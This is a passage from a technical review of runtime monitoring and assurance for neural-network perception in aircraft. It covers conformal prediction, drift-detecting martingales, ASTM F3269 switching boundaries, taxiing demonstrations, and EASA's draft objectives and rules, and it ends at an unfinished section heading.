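New kinds of objects can be harder to detect than noise. In *Assurance Monitoring in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Koutsoukos tested a monitor on Boeing's airport images, with aeroplanes and ground vehicles as the known classes and people as the unknown one. The area under the ROC curve was about 0.85, so in about 85% of random pairs of one unfamiliar and one familiar image, the unfamiliar image got the higher strangeness score. If both sets of scores follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that falsely flags 5% of familiar images would catch only about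 43% of the people.

### Conformal prediction

The monitors described so far come with no guarantee. Conformal prediction provides one by using held-out examples to set an error bound, and it assumes nothing about how the network works or how its errors are distributed.

The developers collect $n$ labelled calibration images that the network did not train on. For each they compute a score that grows with the error, such as the number of pixels by which the true edge of the runway lies outside the predicted edge. They sort the scores and choose a permitted failure rate $\alpha$. The bound $q$ is the score in position $\lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. For a new image with score $s_{n+1}$, the coverage statement is

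$$P(s_{n+1} \le q) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

With 99 calibration images and $\alpha$ = 0.1, $q$ is the 90th smallest score. The new score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the first 90.

The argument requires exchangeability, which means every ordering of the 100 scores is equally likely. Independent images from one distribution are exchangeable. If haze makes new errors larger, the new score tends to rank near the top and the argument fails. It can also fail without a shift, because consecutive video frames are not exchangeable with calibration images from many flights.

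Even when it holds, the guarantee is an average over random calibration sets and random new images, so it does not apply to each condition separately. Suppose the bound holds for 93% of daytime images and 33% of dusk images. With the earlier mix of 95% daytime and 5% dusk, overall coverage is 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.33 = 90%, which is the guaranteed level. If dusk landings then rise to half of the total, coverage drops to 63%.

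#### Runway boxes with a margin

In *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) apply conformal prediction to the box that a landing system uses to crop the image. A box that is slightly too small can cut off a corner of the runway, and the position estimate becomes unreliable with fewer than three visible corners. To reduce this risk, they enlarge each box by a conformal margin so that it contains the whole runway with a chosen probability.

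The target was for 70% of the enlarged boxes to contain the whole runway. Any of a box's four sides can fail, so the method allowed each side a quarter of the 30% failure rate, or 7.5%. The failures add up to 30% only if no two sides ever fail on the same image, so the method tends to be cautious. Across two detectors and two ways of enlarging the boxes, 73.9% to 77.1% of the boxes contained the whole runway.

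They also propose a stricter version of average precision, conformal mean average precision (C-mAP), which counts a box as correct only if it overlaps the true box well enough and contains all of it. One detector's ordinary score was 96.88 out of 100, but its C-mAP was 0.77 because nearly every box cut off a small part of the runway. Enlarging the boxes by a fixed number of pixels raised its C-mAP to 56.86 and lowered its ordinary score to 92.67.

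The margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side. A fixed margin matters most at long range, where boxes are small. One detector's margins, 11.8 pixels on the left and 8.9 on the right, would widen a 10-pixel box to about 31 pixels. That may be acceptable for a crop but would be far too loose for estimating position.

A 70% guarantee also allows up to three boxes in ten to cut off part of the runway. A stricter guarantee needs more calibration images. For a failure rate $\alpha$ and $n$ images, the position $\lceil (1-\alpha/4)(n+1) \rceil$ used for each of the four sides exists only if $n$ is at least $4/\alpha - 1$. A 1% failure rate therefore needs at least 399 images, and a rate of one in a million needs about four million. The guarantee is an average over runway boxes, not over approaches. It applies only to boxes that the software has paired with a real runway, so it does not cover runways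 that the detector misses. Zouzou and colleagues state that the guarantee depends on calibration conditions matching those in use.

### Tests for drift

Developers can also test exchangeability instead of assuming it. *WATCH* (2025) describes conformal test martingales as a way to do this continually as data arrive. For each new image, the monitor computes a p-value, the share of calibration images with a strangeness score at least as high as the new image's. The p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if nothing has changed, but small ones should become more common if the images are becoming stranger.

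The monitor keeps a running total that works like a gambler's wealth. It starts at 1, and each new p-value $p$ multiplies it by $\epsilon p^{\epsilon-1}$, where $\epsilon$ is between 0 and 1. With $\epsilon$ = 0.5 the factor is $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, so a p-value of 0.01 multiplies the wealth by 5 and a p-value of 0.5 multiplies it by about 0.7. If the p-values are evenly spread, the average factor is exactly 1, and no gambler can expect to profit. Ville's inequality then limits the chance of ever getting rich by luck:

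$$P(\text{wealth ever reaches } \lambda) \le \frac{1}{\lambda}.$$

*Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) gives the example of an alarm that sounds when the wealth reaches 100. The chance that it ever sounds falsely is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. Three images in a row with p-values of 0.01 would set it off, because each multiplies the wealth by 5, raising it from 1 to 125. The false-alarm guarantee is an average over whole streams of images. It does not limit how many shifts the monitor misses, and the alarm does not identify which outputs are wrong.

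Video violates the assumption here too. If an approach is hazier than 90% of the calibration images but the network can still handle it, each frame has a p-value of about 0.1, which multiplies the wealth by 1.58, and the alarm sounds at the eleventh frame. About one approach in ten would be this hazy, so the false alarm rate would be closer to 10% per approach than to 1% for all time.

In one version of the monitor in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Cai and Koutsoukos (2020) calculate the wealth over only the last few frames, but they concede that the p-values may still not be independent. The bound of $1/\lambda$ therefore no longer applies, and evidence that the monitor works has to come from experiments.

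Two versions of the monitor were tested on a simulated car that brakes for a stopped vehicle. The perception network had been trained on light rain, and in 92 of 200 runs the rain became heavier than that. In one of these, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 m and the car crashed. Depending on the settings, the monitors raised between 0 and 2 false alarms in the 108 ordinary runs, and they missed none of the 92 shifts. They detected the shifts after an average of 12 to 21 frames, or about 0.6 to 1 second. An aircraft on approach at 70 m/s would travel 42 to 73 m in that time.

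These results are encouraging, but they cover one kind of shift in one simulator. By the rule of three, no misses in 92 runs is compatible with a true miss rate of about 3%. Cai and Koutsoukos also searched for thresholds that gave a short delay, apparently on the same 200 runs, so the error counts may understate how often the monitors err.

#### Shifts that come late

A simple martingale reacts slowly after a long run of ordinary images. With $\epsilon$ = 0.5 and evenly spread p-values, its wealth typically shrinks by about 18% per image. After 1,000 ordinary images, it would take about 123 images with p-values of 0.01 for the wealth to reach 100, compared with three at the start.

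*Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) solves this by splitting the initial stake among many gamblers, each of whom starts betting at a different time. The gambler who starts just after the shift has lost nothing. For example, if the gambler starting at image $t$ holds a share of $1/(t(t+1))$, the one starting after 1,000 images has about a millionth of the stake and needs 12 strange images to reach 100. The delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift, and Liu and colleagues prove that no method with the same control of false alarms can do fundamentally better. In experiments on synthetic data and corrupted photographs, when the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 ordinary samples, their method detected it two to five times faster than earlier methods did.

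They also compare new images with a fixed reference set. Some earlier martingales rank each image against all previous ones, so after a shift the unfamiliar images join the comparison group and gradually begin to look normal. Because a finite reference set only approximates the true distribution, the method applies a small penalty to each bet. Its theory still assumes that scores are independent, but scores from video frames are not.

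### Adjusting the bound in flight

Adaptive conformal prediction drops the assumption of exchangeability and corrects itself from its own mistakes. Let $\delta$ be the target failure rate and $\delta_t$ the rate that the monitor uses at step $t$. If the last bound failed, $e_t$ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The update is

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t + \gamma(\delta - e_t),$$

where $\gamma$ sets the speed of adjustment. After a failure $\delta_t$ falls, which makes the next bound wider. After a success it rises slightly.

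Lin and colleagues use this to predict STL robustness values. A network predicts a vehicle's path over the next five steps, and the monitor computes the robustness value of "stay clear of obstacles" along that path. The monitor raises an alarm if the value is smaller than the current bound on the prediction error. The system also learns incrementally by saving cases with large errors and training extra prediction networks on them. It then picks the network whose training data best match the current situation.

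Their guarantee holds for any shift, but it is an average over time. With $\delta$ = 0.1 and $\gamma$ = 0.005, the values they used, the share of failed bounds over $T$ steps is at most

$$0.1 + \frac{0.1 + 0.005}{0.005\,T} = 0.1 + \frac{21}{T}.$$

For a run of 200 steps, the limit is 20.5%, compared with the target of 10%. It takes 2,100 steps for the limit to come within one percentage point of the target. Failures can also cluster: starting from $\delta_t$ = 0.1, about 22 bounds in a row can fail before $\delta_t$ reaches zero and the bound becomes wide enough to cover everything. An aircraft might meet its target on average over a whole flight even if all the failures occur in the last few seconds of the approach.

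Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated one-tenth-scale car with a faulty lidar in a corridor, and on a simulated race car in heavier traffic than in training. The table lists recall (the share of collisions predicted), then precision (the share of alarms that were right).

| Setting | Ordinary conformal | Adaptive | Adaptive with incremental learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small car, five lidar rays missing | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.94 / 0.76 |
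| Small car, heavy lidar noise | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.98 / 0.79 |
| Race car, five other vehicles | 0.90 / 0.67 | 0.97 / 0.54 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

When the lidar rays were missing, adaptation alone did not improve recall, and the entire gain came from retraining. The extra networks had trained for thousands of passes on data from the same fault, so the fault was no longer unfamiliar. The result shows how well a system can recover after a shift, but it is much weaker evidence of how the system performs when it first encounters one.

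To set $e_t$ for the update, the monitor must also check a few steps later whether its bound held. Lin and colleagues assume that it has the exact positions of the vehicle and all obstacles, but a landing aircraft does not have this information. If the true position becomes available only after landing, from surveyed points or a more accurate recording, developers could adjust the bound between flights, but not during the approach in which the light changed.

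## How do limits found before flight guide decisions in the air?

An alarm about a perception network protects the aircraft only if something safer can take over in time. Runtime assurance (RTA) is an architecture that provides this fallback. Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues (2013), in *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems*, credit the original concept to Barron Associates and Lockheed Martin in the early 2000s, and note that it resembles the Simplex architecture from Carnegie Mellon University. In both designs, an advanced controller works inside a boundary that engineers set before flight. A monitor predicts when the aircraft will cross the boundary, early enough to switch to a simpler controller.

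ASTM International, a standards organisation, published a version for unmanned aircraft as F3269 in 2017 and revised it in 2021. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues explain the revision in *ASTM F3269*. In the revised standard's terms, the perception network is a "complex function", one that the usual methods cannot assure. An input manager checks incoming data for consistency. A safety monitor tracks the network's output, or just the behaviour of the whole aircraft, and determines whether the network's output is reliable enough to use. A switch passes on either that output or the output of a recovery function, the assured fallback.

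The monitor, switch and fallback need the same level of assurance that the network's job would normally require. In return, developers can improve the network later with few changes to the approval.

F3269 also requires, at every operating point, a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, developers have to add it or forbid the network's use there. The permitted conditions can therefore be narrower than those in which the network performs well.

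### Where to put the switching boundary

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior* (2021) distinguishes the predefined bounds, which the aircraft must never cross, from a trigger threshold derived from them, at which the monitor acts before the aircraft reaches the bounds. If the aircraft crosses the bounds, the RTA system has failed. Torens and colleagues note that the standard leaves designers to work out the threshold. They recommend a scheme by John Schierman and colleagues that formally defines three safety regions (Type I, II and III), which designers can use to place warning and switching boundaries.

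A taxiing aircraft's possible positions could be divided into three nested regions. The outermost contains every position within the hard limit. The middle one contains the positions from which the fallback could keep the aircraft within that limit if it took over immediately. The innermost contains the positions from which the aircraft cannot leave the middle region before the monitor detects a problem and switches to the fallback. The network may steer only while the aircraft is in the innermost region.

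Suppose the hard limit is 4 m from the centreline and the aircraft never drifts sideways faster than 0.5 m/s. Detection and switching take 1 s, and the fallback needs another 1.5 s to stop the drift, so the total is 2.5 s. The perception error is at most 0.7 m. The monitor must then switch at an estimated offset of

$$4 - (0.5 \times 2.5) - 0.7 = 2.05 \text{ m}.$$

At that estimate, the true offset could already be 2.75 m, the edge of the innermost region. One second later it could be 3.25 m, the edge of the middle region, where the fallback takes over. The drift stops before the offset exceeds 4 m.

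Each number in the sum is an assumption that can fail. At a taxiing speed of 5 m/s, a drift of 0.5 m/s means the heading is about 6° off the centreline. At 10° off, the drift is 0.87 m/s and the boundary has to move in to 1.13 m. The system therefore needs either a separate limit on heading or a boundary that moves with the drift. ASTM allows both static and dynamic thresholds. If low sun increases the perception error to 1.5 m, the true offset can be 3.55 m when the estimate is 2.05 m. The aircraft could then reach the hard limit in 0.9 s, before the fallback has started.

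In *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) propose calculating during operation how confident one can be that such assumptions still hold. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* describes how to automatically derive assumptions about a network's outputs before operation and then use them as monitors.

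A warning for a pilot must leave more room for drift. If a pilot takes 4 s longer to respond than the automatic fallback, the aircraft can drift another 2 m, so the warning boundary would have to be 5 cm from the centreline and the warning would be on almost all the time. On these figures, a pilot could not be the main fallback unless the aircraft taxied more slowly.

### The Collins Aerospace taxiing demonstration

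*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) presents an early demonstration by Collins Aerospace that used Boeing's TaxiNet. The monitor could issue three commands: normal, slow or halt. Slowing gave the network time to improve its estimate and reduced unnecessary stops on the runway. In the worked example, halving the speed halves the drift and moves the switching boundary out from 2.05 m to about 2.7 m.

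Three monitors estimated the offset without the network:

- The preferred monitor added up velocity readings from satellite navigation.
- A second used conventional image processing to find the centreline, and took over when satellite navigation was missing or less accurate. It could also correct the first monitor's position.
- A third added up acceleration readings from the inertial sensors when neither of the others was available.

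Another monitor checked whether the camera image resembled the training data, and the system used the result to decide when it could recover from a temporary slowdown or halt. Collins used formal specifications to generate the software that selected a monitor and chose the command, and this software came with proofs of correctness.

To provoke failures, the team trained one network only on morning images and had it steer at 4 pm, then trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. These runs were illustrative, and Cofer gives no rates of missed failures or false alarms.

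Cofer also asks whether engineers can build monitors and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. For taxiing, the backup is easy because the aircraft can brake, but the monitors are harder. Conventional image processing is easier to verify than a network, but worn paint or skid marks could cause errors in both. Inertial sensors do not depend on paint, but their errors grow quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² gives a position error of 0.5 m after 10 s and 4.5 m after 30 s. Satellite navigation avoids both problems, but an aircraft with an accurate enough signal may not need the camera. The demonstration is therefore convincing only for an aircraft that can stop and has several good sensors.

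### From NASA's maps to rules in flight

NASA researchers have gone further in turning measurements made before flight into rules for the monitor. In *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components* (2022), He, Schumann and Yu combined two tools to study a similar taxiing system. Before flight, SYSAI (System Analysis using Statistical AI) maps the conditions under which the system works, and R2U2, the temporal-logic monitor, then checks those conditions during operation.

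SYSAI chooses a starting position, heading and other conditions, runs the taxiing system in the X-Plane simulator and records the result. Like Moss and colleagues' search, it uses a statistical model of the runs so far to choose the next ones, mostly near the predicted boundary between success and failure. The choice of runs matters because each takes about three minutes, so a thousand would take 50 hours on one simulator.

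The first experiment varied the starting position and heading at 9 am in clear weather. A run succeeded if the aircraft stayed within a set distance of the centreline. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 ft (9.1 m), about half did at 40 ft (12.2 m), and all did at 50 ft (15.2 m). At 40 ft, runs that started left of the centreline succeeded much more often than those that started right of it. These limits are far looser than the 1.5 m that Boeing required of TaxiNet, so a successful run is only weak evidence of good tracking.

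The team then varied the time of day, keeping the 40 ft limit. Results were satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm. Images from earlier in the morning were darker than the training images, and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow fell across the view, as in Fremont and colleagues' tests.

In a third experiment, a black square covered part of the image to represent dirt or an insect on the lens. The square made little difference in many positions, but it posed a serious risk near the horizon and in an area close to the front wheel, where the network probably looks for the centreline. Conventional software therefore locates the obstruction and compares its position with SYSAI's map to calculate a risk value, and R2U2 checks whether a high value persists. This avoids the many unnecessary alarms that would result from shutting the network down for any speck.

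#### Choosing between two networks

He and Schumann added a second network in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (2024). If the active network breaks a requirement, R2U2 first checks whether the other one suits the conditions, and it uses the assured fallback only if neither network does. The fallback could be dead reckoning (working out position from speed and heading) or stopping and contacting a remote operator.

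They list 28 requirements. Some are ordinary checks, for example that the aircraft is on the right runway. Others come directly from SYSAI's results.

| Result in simulation | Condition that R2U2 checks |
|---|---|
| Only some starting positions and headings keep the aircraft within 40 ft | The start lies inside a simple shape, such as an ellipse, that approximates the safe region |
| Performance drops early and late in the day | Local time is between 9:00 and 14:30 |
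| Network 1 is slightly biased left of the centreline, and network 2 has large errors well to the right | Network 2 steers on the left, and network 1 steers beyond a set offset on the right |
| Dirt in certain places disrupts network 1 more than network 2 | If dirt appears there while network 1 is active, network 2 takes over |

The time limit shows how approximate such rules can be. The 2022 study found satisfactory results only until about 1 pm, and the 2024 study reports a drop after 2 pm, yet the rule allows operation until 2:30 pm. Time of day is also a poor measure of light, because the shadow's position at 2:30 depends on the season and the runway's direction, and there is no shadow under thick cloud.

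The rule for choosing a network by offset relies on the networks' own estimates of that offset, so an estimate on the wrong side of the centreline could select the wrong network. It is also unclear how much the aircraft gains from having both networks, since the controller compensated for the errors of each and each steered satisfactorily alone.

In a 2023 version of the work, He and Schumann give an example of a complete switching rule. With $\mathbf{H}$ for "historically" (true at every step in the interval), it is roughly

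$$\text{tracking on} \;\land\; \mathbf{H}_{[0,20\text{ s}]}\,\lnot(\text{network 2 active}) \;\land\; \text{time} > 11{:}00 \;\land\; \mathbf{H}_{[0,10\text{ s}]}\,(\text{fuzziness} > \theta).$$

Network 2 may take over after 11 am if the image has been fuzzy for ten seconds and network 2 has been inactive for the last twenty. If fog arrives at noon, the switch can happen no sooner than ten seconds later. An aircraft drifting at 0.5 m/s would move 5 m in that time, more than the 4 m limit in the worked example. Such a rule can improve performance, but a faster monitor has to keep the aircraft within the hard limit. The 2024 design reads its signals once a second, and that interval would also take up a large part of a 2.5-second allowance.

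The monitor should react to how conditions are changing as well as to what they are now. If they are moving from network 1's safe region into network 2's, the monitor can switch networks. If they are moving out of both regions, it must use the fallback, even though the active network is still performing well.

R2U2's verdict shows only that conditions match a region that looked safe in simulation. He and Schumann go too far when they describe it as assured evidence that the chosen network performs safely. The published experiments measure the networks but don't test the switching, so they don't show how often the complete system would switch correctly, too late or without need.

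### What an alarm should cost

SYSAI's boundaries separate success from failure, but many monitors produce a score instead, and designers have to decide how high it must be to trigger the fallback. If $p$ is the probability that the network is wrong given the current score, $C_E$ the cost of using a wrong output and $C_F$ the cost of the fallback, an alarm is worthwhile when

$$p\,C_E > C_F, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p > \frac{C_F}{C_E}.$$

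In Dario and colleagues' runway experiment, 18.1% of the outputs that their best single monitor accepted were still wrong. If using a wrong output is ten times as bad as rejecting an image, accepted outputs are worth using only when fewer than 10% of them are wrong, so it would be better to reject every image than to rely on this monitor.

The next table uses invented figures for a better monitor. The network makes a dangerous error on 1% of 10,000 approaches, and every alarm leads to a go-around, in which the aircraft abandons the landing and climbs away. The last three columns give the total penalty, measured in go-arounds.

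| Setting | Errors missed | False alarms on good approaches | Missed error costs 10 | Missed error costs 100 | Missed error costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 20% | 1% | 379 | 2,179 | 20,179 |
| Medium | 5% | 5% | 640 | 1,090 | 5,590 |
| Strict | 1% | 15% | 1,594 | 1,684 | 2,584 |

At the medium setting, for example, the monitor misses 5 of the 100 errors and causes 590 go-arounds, of which 95 are justified and 495 are unnecessary. If a missed error counts as much as 100 go-arounds, the total is 5 × 100 + 590 = 1,090. The best setting changes from loose to medium to strict as missed errors are given more weight.

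The best threshold also changes with the error rate. Suppose a missed error carries a penalty of 100, but the network now fails on 10% of approaches because more of them are at dusk. The total penalty is then 6,400 for the medium setting and 3,340 for the strict one. A threshold that was right for the original mix of conditions is now too loose.

Designers of a safety-critical system, however, must first discard any setting that misses too many errors to meet the safety target. They can then compare average costs among the rest. Even the strict setting in the table lets through one dangerous error in 10,000 approaches, so something else would have to catch most of those errors.

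The consequences of an error also depend on what alternatives the aircraft has at the time. For the people detector on an air taxi, Torens and colleagues note that a missed person creates an immediate danger, while a false detection only prevents an automatic landing. But that is safe only while the aircraft can land elsewhere. False detections at several landing sites at once could rule out the alternatives, and an attacker might cause them deliberately.

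### Waiting for several alarms

Designers can reduce false alarms by waiting for more than one bad frame. Suppose a monitor wrongly rejects 5% of good frames, and the system acts only if it rejects at least three of the last five. If the frames are independent, the probability of this is

$$\binom{5}{3}0.05^3\,0.95^2 + \binom{5}{4}0.05^4\,0.95 + 0.05^5 \approx 0.0012,$$

or about 0.1%. If the monitor rejects 80% of bad frames, the same rule still detects a lasting failure in 94% of five-frame windows.

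Even at a rate of 0.1% per window, the rule would start about two false alarms in an approach of 3,000 frames. Requiring five rejections in a row would cut this to about one false alarm per 1,100 approaches, but a monitor that rejects 80% of bad frames would then react in only 33% of windows during a real failure.

In practice, haze and similar causes affect whole approaches, so the frames are not independent. If the monitor rejects every frame on the haziest 5% of approaches and none on the others, both rules give a false alarm on 5% of approaches, and waiting only delays the alarm. Waiting filters out brief disturbances, such as a flash of glare, but not those that outlast the wait. Developers therefore have to measure false alarms per approach, on complete recordings, instead of calculating them from a per-frame rate.

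He et al. use a monitor that tolerates heading errors outside ±10° for less than two seconds. It can also limit these disturbances to three within 20 seconds, which detects a network that fails briefly but repeatedly. Any waiting time has to fit within the time allowance for the switching boundary. Waiting for five frames at ten frames a second takes half a second, during which the aircraft in the worked example can drift 25 cm.

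### Switching back

Once the fallback has steered the aircraft back towards the centreline, the monitor's condition is no longer true. If the network immediately resumes control, the aircraft may drift out again, and control will alternate between the network and the fallback. Nagarajan and colleagues call this chattering and require designers to prevent it.

One remedy is to use different boundaries in each direction. The system could stop using the network when the estimate reaches 2.05 m and return to it only after the estimate has stayed below 1 m for ten seconds. He and Schumann include a requirement limiting how often the system may switch between the same two components. They also suggest phasing one output out gradually, because an abrupt change could jerk the steering. This takes time, so it suits switching between two working networks better than leaving a failing one.

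Neither remedy addresses the cause. If the network failed because of the aircraft's shadow, the shadow is still there when the aircraft returns to the centre. It is sounder to re-enable the network only when the condition that caused the failure has gone, as Torfah and colleagues did when they returned control to TaxiNet only after the skid marks ended. This works if the monitor can identify the cause. If it can detect only that the estimates were poor, ten uneventful seconds under the fallback are little evidence that the network has recovered.

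The 2017 edition of F3269 allowed the fallback to take control temporarily or for the rest of the flight, and treated repeated recoveries in one flight as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly. The 2021 edition still lets the monitor return control. Torens and colleagues leave open whether a network should be used again after an alarm. If one alarm disables it permanently and the aircraft often leaves the network's ODD, the network will rarely be available. Developers would then need a more reliable network, a fallback that performs nearly as well, or a narrower range of operations.

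Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023) treat this as the problem of designing switching logic that assures safety while using the untrusted controller as much as possible. For perception, that logic can be no more reliable than the evidence about when the network works.

### Pilots, go-arounds and cases with no safe option

F3269 allows a human to act as the recovery function. In one of Nagarajan and colleagues' examples, a learning autopilot has an automatic fallback, and the pilot is a second fallback who can disengage the autopilot or take the controls. Ancel et al. (2024) flight-tested a NASA system in which highly assured equipment monitors unassured commercial equipment and intervenes, automatically or through the pilot, when risk exceeds a set threshold.

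The design by Torens and colleagues shows the pilot the camera image, a warning light when the network is outside its operational design domain (ODD), and a count of the images from the last 30 seconds that were outside the ODD. They also suggest several warning levels before the final limit, so that the pilot has time to prepare.

But a pilot may not be able to respond to a warning. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) describe an F-16 student pilot who lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 ft to below 8,000 ft in less than ten seconds while pull-up warnings sounded. Automatic ground collision avoidance, which takes over the controls in such cases, is the first worked example in F3269.

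A go-around is an attractive fallback for a landing aircraft because the climb does not depend on seeing the runway, but it needs height. An aircraft descending at 3° and 70 m/s loses about 3.7 m of height per second. If the pull-up starts 2.5 s after the first bad frame, the aircraft loses about 9 m before the pull-up and about 3 m more while stopping the descent at an upward acceleration of 2 m/s². If it was below about 12.5 m at the first bad frame, its wheels would touch the ground before it climbed. That may be acceptable on the runway but not beside it, where a wrong position estimate could have put the aircraft. The landing cone that Cappi and colleagues define extends down to heights of 6 to 10 m, so a network could be within its ODD when a go-around is no longer a safe fallback.

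A go-around does not remove the fog or low sun that caused the alarm, so a second approach with the same camera will probably fail too. The aircraft therefore needs another landing aid or enough fuel to reach another airport.

Clark and colleagues use the example of two aircraft that must stay at least five miles apart to show that sometimes every option is unsafe. For flying straight ahead, turning left and turning right, they calculate the set of relative positions from which each manoeuvre leads to a conflict. Where all three sets overlap, no available manoeuvre prevents the conflict. A monitor must therefore raise its alarm before the aircraft enter this region, because even an accurate alarm is too late once they are inside it.

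F3269's coverage rule is meant to keep the network from operating where there is no safe fallback. Designers can still choose an emergency action that limits the harm. In a DLR cargo drone project, for example, the monitor ends the flight if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it does not fly over people. That is possible only because the drone flies over unpopulated land and carries no passengers.

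For a landing aircraft, the decision to land or go around must come while a go-around is still safe. With the figures above, the monitor must confirm the position by a height of 12.5 m, which leaves about 3.4 s of descent. In that time, an acceleration error of 0.01 m/s² would add only 6 cm of position error, and a velocity error of 0.1 m/s would add 34 cm. Inertial sensors could therefore guide the aircraft through those last seconds if the camera failed, provided the last confirmed position was correct.

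## What do aviation regulators and standards ask for?

Neither EASA nor the FAA has binding rules yet on how to monitor a perception network in flight. The most detailed expectations are in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, from March 2024. EASA describes them as a first set of usable objectives, not definitive guidance, and warns that following them does not guarantee approval. But EASA may cite them in a Certification Review Item, which records what an applicant has to show on a particular point. A company developing a landing camera therefore has good reason to treat them as requirements.

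### EASA's objectives for monitoring

For some objectives EASA adds an "anticipated means of compliance", which outlines the evidence it expects to accept.

| Objective | What EASA asks the developer to do | Anticipated means of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| DA-02 | Write requirements for the learned component, including ODD monitoring, performance monitoring and detection of out-of-distribution inputs | None |
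| DA-03 | Define the ODD's parameters and trace them to the OD where applicable | Base the definition on industry standards, with attention to edge cases, novelties and outliers |
| EXP-05 | Monitor that inputs stay within the ODD, in both range and distribution | None |
| EXP-06 | Monitor that outputs stay within specified performance boundaries | None |
| EXP-07 | Monitor that confidence in the outputs stays within a specified level | Compute a level of confidence |
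| SRM-01 | Decide whether the remaining risk calls for a separate layer of protection | Consider how fully the other objectives are met, service experience, the level of AI and criticality |
| SRM-02 | Provide that layer | Monitor the output and fall back on a traditional backup, or let the user switch the function off |

A developer can meet DA-02 with a set of written requirements, but EASA does not specify the numbers in them. A requirement to "detect 95% of out-of-distribution images" would be untestable, because nobody can sample every kind of unfamiliar image. A usable requirement has to name a condition, such as fog that cuts visibility below 800 m.

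For DA-03, the evidence would be a table of parameters with their ranges and distributions, each linked to its counterpart in the OD. The DLR people detector's height limits would be one row, while image brightness would have no counterpart in the OD. EASA also expects experts to check that the parameters, their ranges and their interdependencies are correct and complete, but it does not specify which parameters a camera needs or how finely to divide them. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* offers a tabular language for specifying parameters and applies it to a collision-avoidance network. An ODD for a camera would also need entries such as "worn paint", for which EASA says only that developers will need a "semantic approach".

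EXP-05 combines two checks. A program can check in every frame whether height or brightness is within a fixed range, but detecting a change in distribution takes many inputs. If more landings move to dusk, the distribution changes even though each landing may still be within every range. The evidence would therefore probably consist of tests of an onboard check, plus a method for detecting drift across many flights. EASA also wants the monitors' results recorded, and gives input drift as an example of what the developer should look for in data from daily operation. It does not define how much drift matters or how often a monitor may miss it. The objective also describes the ODD as the region where performance "is guaranteed", which is a strong claim because the DLR detector missed about one person in eight inside its ODD.

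EXP-06 is the hardest of these objectives to meet, because the aircraft has no correct answer to compare the output with. A developer could offer consistency checks or a comparison with another sensor, but the objective does not specify whether this indirect evidence is enough.

The natural evidence for EXP-07 is calibration, meaning that about 90% of the outputs given 90% confidence should be right. Developers would have to show this separately for dusk, fog and other conditions. The objective specifies no level and does not require the confidence figure to remain accurate under distribution shift.

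EASA added SRM-01 and SRM-02 because it expects that developers sometimes cannot explain a network well enough. To meet both, a developer would need a safety assessment of the remaining risk and tests of the monitor and backup together. But EASA gives no method for quantifying the risk left by a partly met objective, so SRM-01 depends on judgement.

### From guidance to rules

EASA published its first draft rules on AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. The draft responds to the requirements of the EU's AI Act and proposes general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. It covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported a three-month consultation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not published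 its responses as of September. EASA plans a second proposal that will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation.

On 3 June 2026 EASA also released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, with comments due by 12 August. The proposal adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 systems, or "advanced automation", in which the person may be remote or absent (EASA, 2026). This matters for SRM-02 because, when nobody is present to switch the network off, the monitor has to trigger an automatic fallback.

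The missing means of compliance may take longer. EASA's main research project on the subject, MLEAP, dealt with how well models generalise, how robust they are, and whether data are complete and representative. Runtime monitoring was not a main topic. In a September 2026 paper for regulators in Asia and the Pacific, EASA suggests asking applicants how they will detect data drift and declining performance after deployment, but offers no thresholds for judging the answers.

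### The industry standard is late

DA-03 refers developers to industry standards. The one written for this purpose, ED-324 (also called ARP6983), is still unpublished. It comes from a joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International, the European and American bodies that write many aviation standards. In August 2025 the committee planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026. A volume of supporting information and another of use cases are due in June 2027.

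SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the seventh draft, reports that a first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. The draft covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and stay frozen in service. Aviation engineers assign each component a design assurance level (DAL), from A, where an error could contribute to a catastrophe, to E, where it has no effect on safety. The draft allows networks no higher than level C, which corresponds to a "major" failure, and the committee presents this limit as protection against the uncertainties of a new technology. The presentation sets out no requirements for defining an operational design domain (ODD) or building a runtime monitor.

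A landing network whose errors alone could cause a crash would be at level A, so the first edition could not be used to approve it. But the limit applies to the level assigned to the network after the safety assessment, and that level depends on what else in the aircraft can catch its errors.

### The FAA's approach

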